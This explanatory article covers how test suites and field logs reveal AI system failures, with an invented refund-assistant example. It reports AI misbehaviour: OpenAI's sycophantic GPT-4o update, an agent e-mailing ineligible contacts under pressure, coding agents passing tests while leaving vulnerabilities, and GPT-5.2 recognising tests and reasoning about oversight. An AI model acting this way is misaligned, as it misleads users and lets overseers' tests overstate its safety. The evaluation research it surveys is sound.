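# Field Logs and Test Suites as Evidence of How Deployed AI Systems Fail

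## What test suites and field logs record

Companies use AI systems as customer-service agents, programming assistants and research tools. All of these systems sometimes fail, for example by giving a wrong answer or reporting an unfinished job as done. Most of the evidence about such failures is in test suites and field logs. A *test suite* is a fixed set of cases with pass criteria, which developers run offline, usually before release. A *field log* is the stored record of requests, outputs, tool calls and errors from a deployed system. Learning from a field log requires a *log audit*, a systematic review of its records to find, confirm and count failures.

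Testing AI systems before release is now common, but practices for monitoring them afterward are less settled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found that the field still lacks mature methods and even a common vocabulary. They consider tests before release valuable, but note that most take place in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

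Anyone who relies on these records needs to know which source shows how the system fails, and whether the log contains only requests from people and programs using the system to get something done, as it seems to. The second question is easy to forget. Developers also send requests to live systems to check that they work, and those requests can end up in the same log.

### One request from start to finish

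The following example and its figures are invented. An online shop runs a refund assistant that receives 80,000 real requests a month and fails on 3% of them, or 2,400. The shop's engineers and monitoring programs send it another 20,000 requests a month as checks. One log records all 100,000 monthly requests.

A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and that she wants her $60 back. Before calling the language model, the shop's application adds a system prompt and a list of tools to her message. The system prompt contains the developers' standing instructions to verify identity, refund up to $100 and pass larger claims to a colleague. The tools are functions in the shop's software that the model can select for the application to run. The model first selects the tool that verifies identity. The application runs it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again.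 On the second call the model selects the refund tool, and on the third the tool that sends a confirmation e-mail. The fourth call produces the reply that the customer reads, so her one message leads to four model calls and three tool runs.

A case in a test suite pairs a message like hers, written in advance, with a statement of what should happen. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a sample case for nearly the same situation. It checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100 dollars and sent a confirmation. It also checks the shop's records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and limits the conversation to ten turns. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Procedures like these, which label an output as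 failed or acceptable, are called *graders*. The guide distinguishes the transcript of a test from its outcome, since an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

What the field log captures depends on what the shop chose to store. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets formats for recording what software does, has drafted one for calls to language models. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each operation gets an entry of its own, a *span*. The span can hold the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) that went in and came out, and the reason the model stopped. It holds an error type only if the operation ended in an error. By default the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's outputs stay out, since they are often large and sensitive. (The format still had the status "Development"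 in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have moved to a repository of their own, so details may change.)

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* show the effect of that default. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a weather tool, the tool returns rain and 57°F, and a second model call turns this into a sentence. With content capture off, the span for the first call records 47 input tokens, 17 output tokens and a stop for a tool call. The span for the second records 97 input tokens, 52 output tokens and a normal stop. If the application also records its tools, another span contains the tool's name. None of the spans contains the city or the weather, so the log would look the same, apart from slightly different token counts, if the model had told the user it was sunny.

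Under these defaults, the case of the customer with the broken headphones would produce seven spans. None would carry an error type even if her 60 dollars went to somebody else, because the amount and the recipient are tool arguments, which are also left out by default. A shop can opt in to storing the content, and for live systems OpenTelemetry suggests separate storage with its own access controls. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a compromise for a ticket-handling system, in which traces hold scrambled ticket identifiers and can leave out what the user wrote.

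| Part of the request | In a test suite | In a field log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's message | The developer's choice, fixed in advance | Her actual words, if the shop stores content |
| System prompt | The version under test | The version in service, if the shop stores content |
| Model | Name and version | The model the application requested and the one that answered |
| Tool calls | Names, arguments and results, often with required values | Names; arguments and results only by choice |
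| Reply | Full text and a grade | Full text by choice; otherwise its length and why it stopped |
| Right answer | The pass criteria | Usually absent |

### Offline, release, regression and production tests

Developers name some tests for where they run and others for their purpose, so the names overlap. An *offline test* runs on a copy of the system, without real users. Developers use a *release test* to decide whether a new version may go into service. A *regression test* checks that the system still handles what it used to handle. A *production test* sends a made-up request to the live system.

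Maiorano's release test automatically runs a frozen set of support tickets, each with a known correct label, against every candidate version and uses thresholds to compare the results with those of the latest accepted version. A breach of a policy rule, such as asking a customer for a password, blocks the release whatever the overall score. To check that the test worked, Maiorano removed key safety constraints from the system and ran 60 tickets from each of two collections. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one and 93 on the other, and the test rejected the version. Almost any release test would have caught such a crude fault, and a prompt change that spoiled one answer in fifty would be harder to catch.

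Anthropic says regression suites should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken. Tests of what a system can do should start with a low pass rate, and they can move into the regression suite once the system passes them reliably. Many of the best cases come from the field, and Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes a similar practice in its case studies of teams in human resources, infrastructure and analytics, which wrote questions with known answers, collected interactions with users and let experts extend the set. Test suites and field logs therefore overlap more than their definitions suggest, because failures recorded in the log often become regression tests.

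Tests run in production can end up in field logs. For example, an engineer checking whether a refund assistant is running can send it a claim for an order that does not exist. The assistant handles the claim like any other, and the log stores it with customers' claims unless someone has arranged otherwise.

### Failures, error messages and complaints

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) defines a failure as an event in which the running system, under a concrete condition of use, enters a state that its operator cannot accept. A score rates only one output. Meng tried the idea on a digital front desk in the lobby of a financial institution, using 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The 81 answers averaged 23.15 points out of 24, but for five questions the best and worst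 language versions differed by at least three points, and in one case by nine. The pilot has too few answers to give a failure rate, but it shows that an excellent average can hide individual answers that someone should review. Meng's remedy is to record each confirmed failure as a separate case, with the input that triggered it, the state of the repair and the result of the later regression test.

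An error message is a signal from software that an operation went wrong, but it doesn't always mean the system failed. If a refund tool times out and the application tries again successfully, the customer still gets her money. A system can also fail without producing a usable error message. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and ran. In one, a bug saved a web server's error page where the assistant expected news. The language model turned the page into an industry analysis of a fictitious crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest without setting off an alarm. Wu calls this a *silent failure*, one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The signal may still exist. In another incident, a component logged that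 it had fallen back to a cruder mode, but nobody read the entry for five days.

Complaints are an unreliable sign of failure. A customer who missed the deadline may protest a correct refusal, and one who received 90 dollars instead of 60 may not complain at all. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and tilted towards severe problems, and adds that users rarely explain what went wrong. The refund assistant's 2,400 monthly failures will therefore only partly overlap with its error messages and complaints, so neither count can be used as the number of failures.

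### What each source is good for

The suite's first advantage is that developers can run thousands of cases before a customer sees the new version, when a wrong refund costs nobody any money. They can also run the identical case on the old and new versions, which logs don't allow because developers can't have customers repeat their requests. But the same input can lead to different behaviour, as Rao and colleagues point out, so a single pass is weak evidence for a system that has to work every time. Anthropic therefore recommends several trials per case, and calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

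The other great advantage of a test suite is that the right answers are known, but they need upkeep. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark for coding agents, reports that a check by AI agents flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty. In one task, the instructions said to use a directory name, and two agents reported "Sample.app". The test accepted only "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. Other tasks gave away part of the solution, so faults can raise scores as well as lower them. The effect can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark, in part because a grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software scaffold, it scored 95%.

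A field log records what customers asked, in their own words if the shop stores them, with the tools and load of an ordinary working day. A test suite may omit much of this, because someone has to think of a case before adding it. Anthropic's comparison of methods lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" as a strength of production monitoring but also says it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both are right, because a log is good evidence of what the assistant did but poor evidence of what it should have done. For example, a log may show a $60 refund for a pair of headphones. A reviewer has to find out elsewhere whether the shop owed the money, which depends on the condition of the headphones and the returns policy that week.

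Sometimes nobody has written down the right answer. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that seven (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for evaluating their systems. Among the deployed agents in the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production*, 75% had no benchmark set, and their teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. These samples are small, but they suggest that the log is the main evidence for many products. The invented shop's 3% is an assumption. Without written answers to check against, a real shop would have to estimate that figure by judging a sample of requests one at a time.

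### Use by programs, and test traffic

Such an estimate is only as good as the choice of requests that go into it. *Real use* means requests that someone makes to get something done, whether a person makes them or a program acting for one. *Test traffic* means requests made to check the system, again by people or by programs; many products call it synthetic traffic. When test traffic counts as real use in a field log, the result is *log contamination*, which distorts every figure that depends on the count. (The same word also describes the leak of test questions into a model's training data, a separate problem.)

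Whether a request counts as real use depends on its purpose, so requests sent by software can qualify. Wu's assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, many of them at hours when nobody was typing, and all of them served one person who read the results. A log of those jobs would look mechanical, but it would still record real use. The refund assistant may also receive automated requests of this kind. A travel agency's software might file 300 identically worded claims in one night, each for money that a traveller wants back.

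Test traffic can look as human as real use. An engineer may type a made-up story about broken headphones, complete with spelling mistakes, or a language model may play a frustrated customer, as is common in tests of conversational agents. Requests in an A/B test, however, are all real use, because the company gives two versions of a system to different groups of customers and compares the results. An employee who claims a refund for her own broken kettle is also using the system as a customer.

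Ordinary log entries don't record the caller's purpose. The fields that OpenTelemetry lists for a model call cover the model, settings, tokens and server. If a shop kept only the entries whose callers seemed human, it would discard the travel agency's 300 claims and keep the engineer's entry about headphones.

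## Why a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Suppose the shop removes everything except real use from its log and finds that the refund assistant fails on 3% of customers' requests. In the test suite, it failed on only 1.4% of cases. The simplest explanation is that the suite contains a different mix of requests from the one customers send.

### Case mix and suite size

A system's *operational profile* is the set of request types it receives in use, with the share of each. The term comes from reliability engineering for ordinary software. Musa (1999) illustrated it with a telephone service, in which an answered voice call without a pager had a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15. An article on StickyMinds, a software testing website, uses the same service for its examples and defines the profile as a complete set of operations, so it also includes housekeeping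 that no customer requests, such as checking a section of the phone number database.

The profile matters because a failure rate in the field is a weighted average. If requests of kind *i* make up a share pᵢ of real use, and the system fails on a fraction fᵢ of them, then:

field failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

The same formula gives a suite's expected failure rate, with the suite's own shares in place of the customers'.

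Suppose 95% of the refund assistant's requests are common ones, such as a broken item paid for by card, and it fails on 1% of these. The other 5% concern orders paid for partly with a gift voucher, and it fails on 41% of those. Its failure rate in the field is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 41% = 3%. The developers' suite has 200 cases, of which 198, or 99%, are common, so the assistant's expected failure rate on the suite is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 41% = 1.4%.

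| Kind of request | Failure rate | Real requests per month | Failures per month | Cases in the suite | Expected failures in the suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 1% | 76,000 | 760 | 198 | 1.98 |
| Voucher | 41% | 4,000 | 1,640 | 2 | 0.82 |
| All | 3% in use, 1.4% in the suite | 80,000 | 2,400 | 200 | 2.80 |

Voucher orders are 5% of the traffic but cause about two thirds of the failures. The test suite has two voucher orders. The assistant has a 59% chance of passing each one, so it has a 35% chance (0.59²) of passing both, in which case the developers see no sign of the problem.

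Developers who know what share of real use each kind of case makes up can correct for this. A suite with 100 common and 100 voucher cases would produce about 42 failures, or 21%, but weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of real use brings the estimate back to 3%. A suite's mix can therefore differ from the operational profile, as long as the suite has enough cases of each kind to measure that kind's failure rate. The shop also needs the shares, which normally come from the field log.

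For a language-model assistant, the hard part is identifying the kinds of request. The designers of a telephone service can list its operations because they built each one, but the shop's customers write whatever they like. The developers may have no reason to treat voucher orders as a separate kind until they notice that the assistant mishandles them.

Many suites deliberately depart from the profile in the other direction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual tests before release as collections of prompts that evaluators chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. These prompts help show how a model behaves in dangerous situations that almost never come up. But the failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often customers will encounter failures, and the collection may still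 be too narrow to provoke a new kind of misbehaviour.

Even a test suite with exactly the same mix of requests as customers send will usually miss a rare failure. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, the chance that it passes 200 independent, representative cases is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The shop's customers would encounter about 80 such failures a month. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one in testing, the developers would need about 3,000 cases. Running the same 200 cases fifteen times can't replace 3,000 different cases if the failure depends on what the customer wrote, because repetition only reveals failures that occur only some of the time on the same input.

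### Tests that repeat the designer's mistake

One of the failures in the personal assistant that Wu built and ran would not have been caught by more test cases of the same design. A component looked for a registry file in three places, but on the live machine the file was somewhere else. This caused the fallback whose log entry nobody read for five days. The component's *unit tests*, which check single pieces of code, passed throughout because their *fixtures*, the files and data that developers prepare for testing, followed the same wrong assumption about where the file would be.

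Wu describes a later incident in which 12 tests passed on text with a heading format that the live program never produced. In service, the code sent three message windows instead of four.

Such mistakes are easy to make with text from a language model. One of Wu's programs identified the parts of a model's answer by position, so it always read a certain line as the title. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later part moved up one place, and users received messages with a separator string as the title. A developer who writes a sample answer for a test will naturally write a complete one, so the test passes. Wu changed the program to find each part by name instead.

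The refund assistant could have the same trouble with vouchers. A developer who believes that every order has a single method of payment will write both the refund tool and the test orders on that basis. The suite would then contain no voucher cases, even if the same developer added another thousand cases. Cases from real failures, which Anthropic recommends as a starting point, are less likely to reflect the developer's belief.

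### Faults between components

Some failures occur even though every component does what its designer intended. In one of Wu's incidents, the agent finished a task and recorded this in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md. The software that ran the agent reserved that filename, and any text in the file switched on a mode in which the model replied with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The component that handled outgoing messages deleted these acknowledgements, so the user got no answer to any message for 13 hours.

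Wu concludes that the incidents came from combinations of simple parts, and that tests cover only the combinations someone imagined. The number of combinations grows quickly. The 40 or so scheduled jobs in Wu's assistant form about 780 pairs, not counting combinations with the models, files and operating system they shared.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for faults of this kind in ToolUniverse, an environment that connects AI agents to scientific databases. An agent calls a *wrapper*, a small program that then calls the database's *API*, its interface for other programs. Information can get lost at either step. The researchers call their study an audit, but they ran test queries rather than reviewing a field log. An AI agent compared documentation and code to suggest possible faults, a second agent ran queries designed to expose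 them, and two of the researchers checked the results for 15 databases by hand.

They confirmed 91 failures in which a call seemed to succeed but returned an incomplete or misleading result without warning the agent or the user. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. For example, the website of BiGG Models, one of the databases, showed which organism a model described, but the API returned an empty field. An agent that reports "no organism given" would pass a test of the agent alone, because it has read its data correctly. The refund assistant would have the same problem if its order tool returned only a customer's ten latest orders and she asked about an older one.

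The 91 failures came from 198 test cases that targeted suspected faults, so they don't measure how common such faults are. But they show that an agent can give a wrong answer because of software that the agent's developers neither wrote nor tested.

### Differences between the test and live environments

Everything worked on the Linux machine where Wu developed the assistant, but Wu ran it on a Mac, where some standard tools behave differently. One of these tools failed on a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days.

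Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same problem in a service with millions of users. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the service distributed requests increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the router tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the earlier ones.

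Two more faults followed in late August. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A change to the code that selects the next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. The compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

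Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Users' reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

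A larger test suite would have done little to help catch the routing fault. No number of cases run on correctly configured test servers would have revealed it. If the developers had sent 200 cases through the live router on August 5, and the router had treated each independently, there would have been a 20% chance (0.992²⁰⁰) that every case reached the right server. On average, fewer than two would have reached the wrong one, and two worse answers in 200 are hard to distinguish from a suite's ordinary variation. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its production systems. This is sensible for faults that exist only in production, although each run also sends test traffic through the live service.

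The software around the model caused another round of complaints in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints came from three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was not affected, so a test that called the model directly would have found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, highlights one of the faults. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A test would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, or simulate the delay, and then continue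 for several turns to catch this.

The instructions in the system prompt are also part of the environment. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records and told an agent to e-mail quarterly results to the firm's clients. Only 14 contacts were eligible. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that there were too few recipients. When the system prompt specified who was eligible, the agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one of those it contacted 220 people.

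Developers who describe a task precisely in a test and then deploy the agent with one vague sentence have therefore tested a different system. Voroshilov invented the firm and the manager's messages, used a single model for nearly all the runs, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The figures can't show how often real agents break the law. But the model, records and complaints were the same in both sets of runs, so the gap between 4 and 13 is good evidence that the wording of the prompt caused the difference in this setting.

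### Faulty test instruments

Faults in the simulation nearly hid this behaviour from Voroshilov's study. If the contact database couldn't interpret a query, it returned an empty result instead of an error, so a reasonable query could appear to match nobody. It ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to select a few contacts returned all of them. Every portfolio look-up gave the same plausible figures. The database also kept its records in the order a script had generated them, so a wider search returned the fifty most compliant contacts. The agent couldn't reach ineligible people whatever it tried, so any agent would have passed a test of whom it contacted.

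Voroshilov discovered the problem with the order of the records by looking for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent, not from a failing test, and threw out 51 pilot runs. The analysis also had faults. A summary table showed zeros for a breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs, and an early tally counted e-mails as sent when a safety control had blocked them.

Wu found a similar fault in the assistant's 827 automated checks of its code and configuration. For months, 67 of these checks ran empty code and so always passed, because the program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a file when it was in another. Wu noticed only when testing a new check by *sabotage*, which means deliberately introducing a fault that the check should catch, and the check still passed. Maiorano also used sabotage by removing safety constraints before a release test. The case of the 67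 checks suggests that developers should run a sabotage test whenever they add a check.

### Pass verdicts that hide bad behaviour

A test can work perfectly and still pass a bad result if its criteria don't cover the flaw. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to write secure code or repair code with a known vulnerability. The researchers ran a syntax check and functional tests on the 1,030 usable results, then checked those that passed with a security scanner and a scoring rule for dangerous combinations. These flagged 252 results, and the researchers confirmed 170 of them as security failures after reviewing each by hand.

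In one task, a program built an operating system command from a user's text, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. Its code passed because the functional tests supplied only harmless text. In 48.2% of the confirmed failures, the agent likewise left out a protection the task needed. In 21.2% it added an incomplete one, and in the remaining 30.6% it introduced a new vulnerability.

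The 170 failures are about 16.5% of the usable results, but this rate doesn't generalize. The researchers chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of patterns they had seen too rarely, and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current coding models. The count may also miss some failures in their sample, since they reviewed only results that the tool or the scoring rule had flagged.

A test's result can also depend on which part of the agent's work it examines. In another set of Voroshilov's runs, the prompt stated who was eligible and the manager complained three times. The agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs but e-mailed such people in only two. A test that checked only who received e-mails would find a breach in 13% of runs, while a test of the searches would find one in 100%. The lower figure measures how often somebody received an unlawful message. A firm that wants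 to know how close its agent comes to sending one needs to check the searches as well. Reading the text of the e-mails wouldn't have revealed the fault in either case, because each e-mail was correct in itself and the fault was in the choice of recipients.

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI's tests had shown. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said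 that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test consisted of real use, with no problem of case mix or invented customers, but it still misled OpenAI because it measured what users liked, and people often like agreement. OpenAI believes the training had a related weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably combined with other changes to weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Field data can therefore lack the same criterion that a test suite lacks, although the full release made the problem clear within about two days.

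### When the model recognises a test

All of these causes would apply even to a system that behaved identically in tests and in service. Language models may behave differently in tests because they can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise this.

Williams and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They collected the model's work on a range of traditional tests, including a mathematics competition, coding tasks and scenarios where a model could deceive or cheat, along with a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. They then used a separate call to GPT-5.2 to classify each record as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records in every test category as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations.

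The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its apparent errors on production conversations mostly involved school assignments and users informally trying out the model. Some of the informal trials may not have been errors, since they are test traffic even when they come from a customer.

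A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, let alone change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked at the reasoning GPT-5.2 produced while it worked. In tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples contained explicit reasoning that it was being evaluated, depending on the group of tests. The figure was 0.018% in production, and the researchers found no cases in capability tests. They also found *metagaming*, which is reasoning about the oversight process, at rates of 0.84% to 76% across the groups of tests and 0.12% in production.

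These results are most troubling for alignment tests, which are meant to find out what a model does when it could get away with misbehaviour. In coding and mathematics, knowing that it is being tested may make little difference, because the model still has to solve the problem. The detection experiment also compared unlike samples, since its production data came from ChatGPT conversations and excluded API traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while several of the tests were coding tasks. The detector could have succeeded partly by telling coding tasks from chat, so a comparison with real coding sessions would be fairer. Still, the format of the requests does seem to matter. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the openings of real ChatGPT conversations to continue, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

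A customer named "Test User" with the order number 00000 would be an obvious sign to the refund assistant that it was being tested. If the assistant verified this customer's identity more carefully than it verifies real customers' identities, the test results would overstate how careful it is in use.

### What Wu's tests missed

By the end of Wu's study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. Its automated indicators still stayed green while it failed in 22 incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, macOS blocked both a backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate from accessing an external drive, and the tools' empty output looked like a normal result. A person reading what the assistant sent discovered about 70% of the silent failures, through reactions such as "this digest looks shallow".

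Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks already in place could have caught them. Wu calls these checks an audit, but they inspect code and configuration, not field-log records. They could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, and could have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. Wu judged that the checks added after the incidents would mostly prevent a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases.

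The low scores are due in large part to how Wu selected the incidents. Wu included an incident only if it had reached service and continued for a time while every automated indicator was green. A fault that a unit test caught on the developer's machine never became an incident, so the tests' share of the discoveries was bound to be close to zero. Wu acknowledges that this result is partly tautological. The same objection applies to the 0%, because the 15 could not include a failure that the checks had prevented. Wu's collection would look exactly the same if the tests and checks had caught 978 faults and let 22 through, stopping 97.8% of all faults.

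The selection also helps explain why people noticed 70% of the failures. No automated signal showed a problem, so a person was the most likely to notice one, although a language-model reviewer that Wu added during the study also found some real faults. Wu concedes that the share may be high because the operator was unusually attentive.

The 87% doesn't have this problem, but it is a judgement about future failures, not a count of failures the checks stopped. Wu made such judgements with Claude, which had helped build the system and write the incident reports, and which also drafted the paper. No independent annotator classified the incidents. A separate exercise provides some support. Wu deliberately damaged the system in 16 ways, ten of them replays of known incidents, and the checks caught all 16, but only after an earlier round had revealed gaps and Wu had added more checks.

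A study of one assistant on one computer can't establish how often tests miss failures elsewhere, and Wu doesn't claim that it can. The individual incidents are better evidence than the percentages, because each has a documented cause and shows a specific way a failure can get past thousands of tests. Wu could report a failure only after somebody had noticed it, so the collection omits any that were still unnoticed when the study ended, and no analysis of the collection could recover them.

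## How a log audit finds failures, and what it cannot see

A log audit can find failures that nobody noticed at the time, because reviewers can check whether the system acted correctly even in records that nobody complained about. Suppose the online shop audits one month of its refund assistant's log, which contains 80,000 real requests. The assistant failed on 3% of them, but the shop doesn't know this yet.

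### From a month of records to a regression test

The shop has to decide what it wants to learn before it reads the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes between improving an evaluation, predicting real-world performance and finding dangerous actions, because each purpose requires a different standard of proof. The next step is to check that the log contains everything needed to answer the question. Missing instructions, actions or outcomes are the most common obstacle. This advice concerns evaluations of agents, but field logs that omit tool-call arguments have the same problem.

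The shop also has to define the population, such as every real refund request in September, excluding the 20,000 checks by engineers and monitoring programs, and choose a unit to count, such as requests or conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) shows how much the unit matters, using data from Cider Chat, a programming assistant at Google. Users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, but those ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Similarly, a failure rate per conversation can be several times the rate per request.

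To estimate the rate, the shop draws 1,000 requests at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people read some of the records before anyone builds an automatic grader. The guide, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations, uses the example of logs from security tests in which models scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read the logs, they found that some models had refused to do the task. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric with four degrees of refusal for a language model to apply. On its first trial, the grader sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the log.

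After grading, reviewers confirm the suspected failures by hand, using the returns policy and other facts from outside the log. The reviewers should not see the grader's verdict beforehand, and one reviewer is often too few. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had found a genuine defect that the other had missed. Reviewers can also report defects that aren't there. In another batch, reviewers suspected 147 problems, but only 85 were confirmed by a second check designed to refute them.

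If the shop confirms 30 failures in its 1,000 requests, it estimates a failure rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, or 1,700 to 3,400 failures a month. About 20 of the 30 would involve orders paid for partly with a voucher. This is a strong clue to the cause, but the shop still has to find out what the assistant does wrong with these orders. Engineers can compare failed voucher requests with successful ones, look at what each tool received and returned, and repeat the request on a copy of the system. The case files that Meng proposes make this easier because they record the conditions under which each failure occurred.

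The last step is to write a regression test, which can easily check the wrong thing. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up to the study of the personal assistant, describes a nightly summary that took nearly all its citations from a single month because the program always sampled the same end of an archive. The first repair passed all 22 of its tests but only moved the sampling to the other end. The tests checked that the mechanism worked, but not which months the user would see. A regression test for the voucher failure should likewise check that the customer gets the right amount back, because a test that only checks whether the refund tool accepts vouchers could pass while she is still underpaid.

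### Why a sample of suspicious records cannot give a rate

Random sampling is a slow way to discover new kinds of failure, since 97 of every 100 refund requests in the sample will be fine. Reviewers do better to look where they suspect failures. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking records with error messages, records that nearly reached a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest oversampling rare but important situations, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis.

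Suppose the shop searches for customers who wrote twice about the same refund and finds 4,000 requests, 1,200 of them failures. A reviewer who reads 200 of these requests will find about 60 failures, or 30%. This figure depends on the search as much as on the assistant. A stricter search might give 60% and a looser one 10%, with no change in the assistant's behaviour. The search also misses another 1,200 failures among the remaining 76,000 requests, and the reviewer would not find them by reading more of the 4,000.

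The shop can still use its sample of suspicious requests to estimate the overall failure rate if it also samples the remaining requests at random. Suspicious requests make up 5% of real use and fail 30% of the time, while the rest make up 95% and fail about 1.6% of the time. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1.6%, or about 3%.

But the weights can make such an estimate very unstable. If the shop reads only 100 of the 76,000 unsuspicious requests, each one represents 760, so finding a single failure among them adds 760 to the estimated monthly total. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in a study where researchers made rare coding failures more frequent, then used weights to estimate the original rate. When the amplified sample covered few of the failures that really occurred, some estimates were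 far too low. Others were far too high because a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate.

### Rare failures and imperfect graders

A large random sample may contain no rarer failures, and a test suite may miss them too. If a system fails on 0.3% of requests, the chance that 1,000 random records contain no failure is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 1,000 therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For *n* clean records, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. For the shop, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean 240 failures a month.

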